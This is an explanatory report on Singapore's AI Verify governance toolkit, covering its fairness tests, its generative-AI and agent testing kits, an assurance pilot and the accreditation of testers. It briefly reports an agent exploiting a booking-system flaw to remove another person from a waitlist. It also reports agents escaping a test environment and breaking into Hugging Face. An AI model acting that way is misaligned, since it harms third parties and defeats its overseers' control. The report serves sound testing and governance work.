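Some companies cannot run the most relevant test. A lender, for example, needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, but data protection rules may restrict the collection or use of that information. If a lender has not tested by ethnicity, it may lack the data, and the missing test is not evidence that its model treats ethnic groups equally.

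The company also chooses the test data and the version of the model. If a lender tests its model only on applicants with complete records, the result may not apply to people with irregular work or a short credit history. A later change to the model can alter its fairness, and the old report will not reflect this.

In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared how organisations had used governance tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore. She identified users' interests and motivations, and how they apply and interpret the metrics, as areas for further study. Motives matter for AI Verify because a company that wants to reassure a customer has a reason to prefer the more flattering of two defensible metrics, even if it is acting honestly.

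The process checks offer some protection, since a reader can ask for the company's records of how it made these choices. A company testing its own model can also give the work to people who didn't build it. Earlier open-source libraries were difficult for anyone but a data scientist to use, whereas a bank's risk department can run AI Verify separately from the development team. Customers still have to trust the bank, a problem that the Foundation's newer scheme to accredit outside testers addresses more directly.

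### The case for a voluntary tool

The main argument for keeping AI Verify voluntary is that the science of AI testing is unfinished. The AI Verify Foundation itself describes the field as nascent, with "significant gaps". A law requiring today's tests could force companies to use methods that researchers later reject.

Kaye and Dixon's criticism partly supports this argument. They warn that unsuitable measures built into policy could influence decisions for years. IMDA can replace SHAP in a voluntary toolkit more easily than a legislature can amend a law that requires it. Kaye also concludes in a later paper that governments should assess their tools properly before release, but that some faults may appear only in use. The problem with the human resources chatbot was one such fault, and it emerged because IMDA had given companies an unfinished product.

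Tools should still be checked before release. Kaye and Dixon want publishers to provide the results of any validation, instructions on when to use a method and when to avoid it, and a way for users to report problems. The Foundation's warning that it has not tested its boundary attack well on tabular data is a good example of such an instruction, but a lender that sees only the finished chart could easily miss it.

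The immaturity of testing is also only part of the reason for Singapore's approach. *Governing intelligence* (2025), a scholarly article on the country's AI policy, describes a broader preference for consensus between government and industry and for voluntary or "quasi" regulation, with a recent shift towards more emphasis on standards. Singapore might therefore have chosen a voluntary scheme even if better tests had existed, and better tests alone may not lead it to make testing compulsory.

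AI Verify is voluntary, so a company that suspects its model is unfair can decline to use it, or can run the tests and keep the report private. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published accounts how often the toolkit finds serious problems or how often companies fix them.

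## Extension to generative AI, agents and outside testers

### Why the original tests do not suit a chatbot

The toolkit's fairness and robustness tests need a single correct answer for each case, such as whether a borrower repaid. But if a customer asks a bank's chatbot why the bank refused a loan, many replies would be acceptable, and a reply can be accurate but leave out the main reason. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) gives the similar example of a summary. People can disagree about whether it is good enough, and no label in a dataset determines who is right.

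The explainability tests do not carry over either, because a typed question has no fixed set of features for them to measure.

Generative systems can also fail in ways that a loan model cannot. They can invent facts (hallucination), produce offensive text, disclose confidential data, or follow malicious instructions that a user has hidden in a prompt. Testing for these faults requires suitable prompts and a way to judge the replies.

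### Project Moonshot

IMDA started work on such tests in October 2023 with the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a programme for developing testing methods and tools with companies. The AI Verify Foundation also published a draft catalogue of existing tests for language models. According to the Foundation's *Resource Library*, the catalogue recommended a minimum set of safety tests for developers to run before releasing a model.

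In 2024, the Foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing language models and the applications that companies build on them. AI Verify Foundation (2024) lists two kinds of test. Benchmarks are standard sets of prompts with a method for scoring the replies, and they cover safety and capability. In automated red-teaming, software attacks the application with prompts designed to make it misbehave.

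The user connects Moonshot to the application through an API, enters an access key and selects a risk to test, such as data disclosure. Moonshot sends prompts to the application, scores the replies and puts the results in a standardised report. If an application revealed personal data in reply to 15 of 500 prompts, its failure rate would be 3%. As with the older toolkit, the company has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

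Robustness testing follows the same logic as in the older toolkit, which adds noise to a dataset. Here the tester rewrites the benchmark's prompts with typing errors, synonyms or different punctuation, then applies the same metric to the new replies.

### The revised testing framework

On 29 May 2025, IMDA released a revised version of AI Verify's written framework that covers both traditional and generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has four elements: principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. The eleven principles are the same as in 2022. Each principle has outcomes that a company should achieve, and each outcome has one or more processes that lead to it. Each process has evidence, usually a document, that the company carried it out.

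Process 1.1.3, a transparency check for generative AI only, shows how outcome, process and evidence fit together for a bank's chatbot. The outcome is that the bank gives users the information they need about the system, at suitable points and in an accessible form. The process is to use labels or disclaimers to tell customers that they are dealing with AI and where its content comes from. As evidence, the bank needs documents showing how it identifies AI-generated content and how it tells customers that the content may contain errors and was not produced by a human.

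The framework suggests interviews, questionnaires or observation of test users to find out what customers have understood. A screenshot of a banner reading "You are chatting with an AI assistant" might support a "Yes" answer, but only such research would show whether customers notice the banner.

The PDF version contains 112 processes. Of these, 94 apply to both types of AI, 10 only to generative AI and 8 only to traditional AI. Five of the 112 call for technical tests, and the rest are process checks. The Foundation's website gives different numbers:

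| Principle | Traditional AI (PDF) | Generative AI (PDF) | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Data governance | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 9 | 9 |
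| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 102 | 104 | 106 |

The website's numbers match the generative AI column for seven of the eleven principles, so they probably come from a version of the generative AI checklist. That checklist is also available as a software tool that produces a summary report. A company with a traditional model can record its answers in an Excel file.

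Six of the ten checks for generative AI alone are under safety. They cover:

- benchmarks and red-teaming for harmful output, with a record of the instructions given to the red-teamers
- a new risk assessment when the company fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) or moves it to a new field
- filters, human moderation or other measures against illegal and dangerous content, such as child sexual abuse material or help with chemical weapons
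- ways to trace the origin of generated content
- tests of whether tracing methods such as watermarks work, including for different demographic groups
- fact-checking methods.

The three checks besides the labelling one concern harmful output about individuals or groups, the accuracy of citations, and personal data in the system's replies.

The fairness checks changed the most. Five of the eight checks that apply only to traditional AI concern fairness, including those on naming sensitive attributes and choosing a fairness metric. For a chatbot, a company instead runs benchmarks and red-teaming, and people such as the product manager and the risk team decide whether the scores are acceptable. These tests will find insults and stereotypes, but they are less suited to finding out whether a chatbot gives poorer advice to one group of customers than to another, unless the company designs prompts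 for that purpose.

### Crosswalks to other frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items in one governance framework to those in another, so that a company can reuse its evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST (2023) matched its requirements to AI Verify's checks. A second crosswalk, on NIST's website (NIST, 2025), covers NIST's additional guidance on generative AI. It pairs the labelling check above with action MP-3.4-001. A bank operating in Singapore and the US could keep one file on how it labels its chatbot and use it for both frameworks.

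The matches are often loose. The 2025 crosswalk assigns 19 different NIST actions to a single AI Verify check, on getting feedback from people outside the development team, so a "Yes" for that check cannot show that a company has carried out all 19. AI Verify labels two of the fairness checks in the crosswalk as for traditional AI only, so a company that completed just the generative AI checklist would miss them. None of AI Verify's reproducibility checks appears in the crosswalk. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* cautions that a listing does not imply NIST's endorsement or that either framework fully covers the other.

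ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the standard's controls to AI Verify's checks, and the Foundation says that companies can use the toolkit to demonstrate alignment with the standard at modest cost. Companies declare alignment themselves, but a certificate requires an audit by a certification body. The auditor also examines matters outside the crosswalk, such as whether managers regularly review the system for governing AI. National accreditation agencies assess the certification bodies, and BSI (2025), a British certification company, announced that it was the first to be accredited for this standard by the UK's agency.

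The ISO crosswalk is also out of date. It matches the standard's requirement for an AI policy to item 12.7, under "Organisational Considerations", a group that is not in the 2025 framework. The nearest equivalent is now accountability check 9.1.1.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Under the revised framework, companies should test their chatbots, but they choose the prompts and decide who judges the replies. IMDA and the Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how specialists make these choices. They announced it in February 2025, and testing ran between March and May.

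The pilot involved 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. The applications included Changi Airport's customer chatbot, a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital, and a coding assistant at NCS. Twelve were for internal users, and twelve had a person checking or acting on the output.

Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and deployed it. The firms tested the whole application as well as the language model inside it, because faults can also arise in the documents, databases and other software connected to the model. The pilot did not include process checks.

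For each application, the participants chose the risks to test, the metrics, the test data and the method of judging the output. Inaccuracy was the most common concern. Choosing a metric could be difficult even when the risk was clear. For example, a test of whether a reply is faithful to its source may check whether the source supports the reply or only whether the source contradicts it. An invented detail that the source never mentions would fail the first version and pass the second. A general score for summaries can also mislead. If a summary of a colonoscopy report gives the wrong number of polyps, a doctor may consider it useless, even if it covers everything else well.

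Some older metrics still worked. MIND Interview's recruitment tool evaluates candidates, so its tester could compare selection rates by sex, race and the two combined.

Thirteen of the 17 participants had difficulty finding suitable test data. Standard benchmarks were little use for checking answers drawn from an organisation's own documents. The hospital had historical records, but staff had to annotate them before software could use them. For the airport, the firm Guardrails AI invented different types of traveller and used a language model to write many questions they might ask.

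Most tests had only a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If an application fails at a constant rate and the prompts are independent, then:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^number of prompts

With 300 prompts, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one reply in 100, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. By the same calculation, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000 prompts. Guardrails AI's co-founder estimated about 10,000 in an article included with the pilot's findings, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance.

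Human experts cannot read that many replies, so most testers used a language model as a judge. The judge receives the prompt, the application's reply and scoring instructions. Human review was about as common. One method was used in 14 cases and the other in 13, but the AI Verify Foundation is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which method. Experts can also score a sample of replies themselves to check whether the judge agrees with them. Without this check, a judge that misses a certain kind of error would miss it across thousands of replies.

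The hospital's tester, Softserve, also checked the application's intermediate steps. The application extracts key facts from medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for monitoring. Softserve compared the extracted facts with an expert's list, then used the decision tree in the medical guidelines to work out which recommendation should follow from those facts. If the final advice was wrong, the hospital could see whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. Both checks used ordinary code, which reduced reliance on a language model as judge.

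Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the results, so the pilot provides evidence about how to test AI applications but not about how safe the 17 applications were.

### The sandbox and the starter kit

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed in July 2025 and continued to pair companies with testers. To qualify, an application had to offer IMDA and the Foundation something new to learn from, such as a type of system or an industry that the pilot had not covered. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that participants must publish limited details of their methods and difficulties but can keep the results confidential. Testers may charge fees, and IMDA and the Foundation planned to pay part of them in some cases. Regulators can observe if the company agrees, but companies should not expect them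 to certify the application.

IMDA turned the lessons into a starter kit, voluntary guidelines for testing applications based on language models. The May 2025 draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to malicious prompts, and Moonshot has ready-made tests for these four risks. The January 2026 final version added bias in decision-making. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* also includes guidance on how much testing to do and how to decide what score is good enough, both of which AI Verify had left to companies.

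### Testing AI agents

AI agents use tools and carry out tasks, so they can do harm even when the final result looks correct. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) described an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have missed the harm to the other person.

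On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design tests for them.
3. Analyse the test results and the logs of the agent's actions.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and retest it.

In the third step, the tester checks which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. In the gym case, the log would show the change to another person's booking. The tester also checks whether safeguards worked, for example whether the system blocked a forbidden action or only recorded it.

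Safety tests must be run carefully. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI Verify's 2025 framework had already called for companies to run safety tests of generative AI in secure environments.

IMDA consulted Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The kit extends the starter kit for language model applications. It is separate from the AI Verify framework, so completing one does not complete the other. The framework's checks are labelled only for traditional and generative AI. A company can use the kit to test an agent and the framework to document how it governs the agent.

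### Accreditation of testing firms

The Foundation's accreditation scheme for testing firms, announced in May 2026, also began operating on 14 October. According to Chee, it started with five firms: Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and the Singapore arm of PwC. All five names also appear among the testers in the 2025 pilot.

The scheme is for companies that offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. A firm that only sells testing software does not qualify. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, sets out the criteria:

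| Area | What the firm has to show |
|---|---|
| Technical ability | It can perform the specific tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as the starter kit for language model applications |
| Good standing | It has a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
| Finances | It is financially sustainable |
| Operations | It has the staff and capacity to do the work |
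| Business scope | Its actual abilities match the services it declares |

The Foundation charges no fee for accreditation, which lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal. Accreditation covers only the types of testing that the Foundation has assessed, so a company looking for a tester needs to check that a firm's accreditation covers the risk the company is worried about.

Accreditation applies to the testing firm and does not certify the systems it tests. The Foundation warns that an accredited firm's assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time and does not cover later changes to the system. The company that buys the test remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

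The scheme partly fulfils the 2022 plan, in which independent firms would test AI systems and certification bodies would approve their reports. The firms now exist, but the scheme does not provide for approval of individual reports. The scheme is also narrower than AI Verify, because its published criteria concern technical tests of generative AI. A bank could hire an accredited firm to test its chatbot, but the accreditation would not necessarily cover the bank's loan model or its answers on the process checklist.

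The Foundation is not fully independent of the firms it assesses, since one of them, Resaro, helped build the Veritas plugin for the Foundation's toolkit. At the start of December 2026, the scheme's launch was still the latest announcement in AI Verify Foundation's *News*, which listed no further accredited firms.
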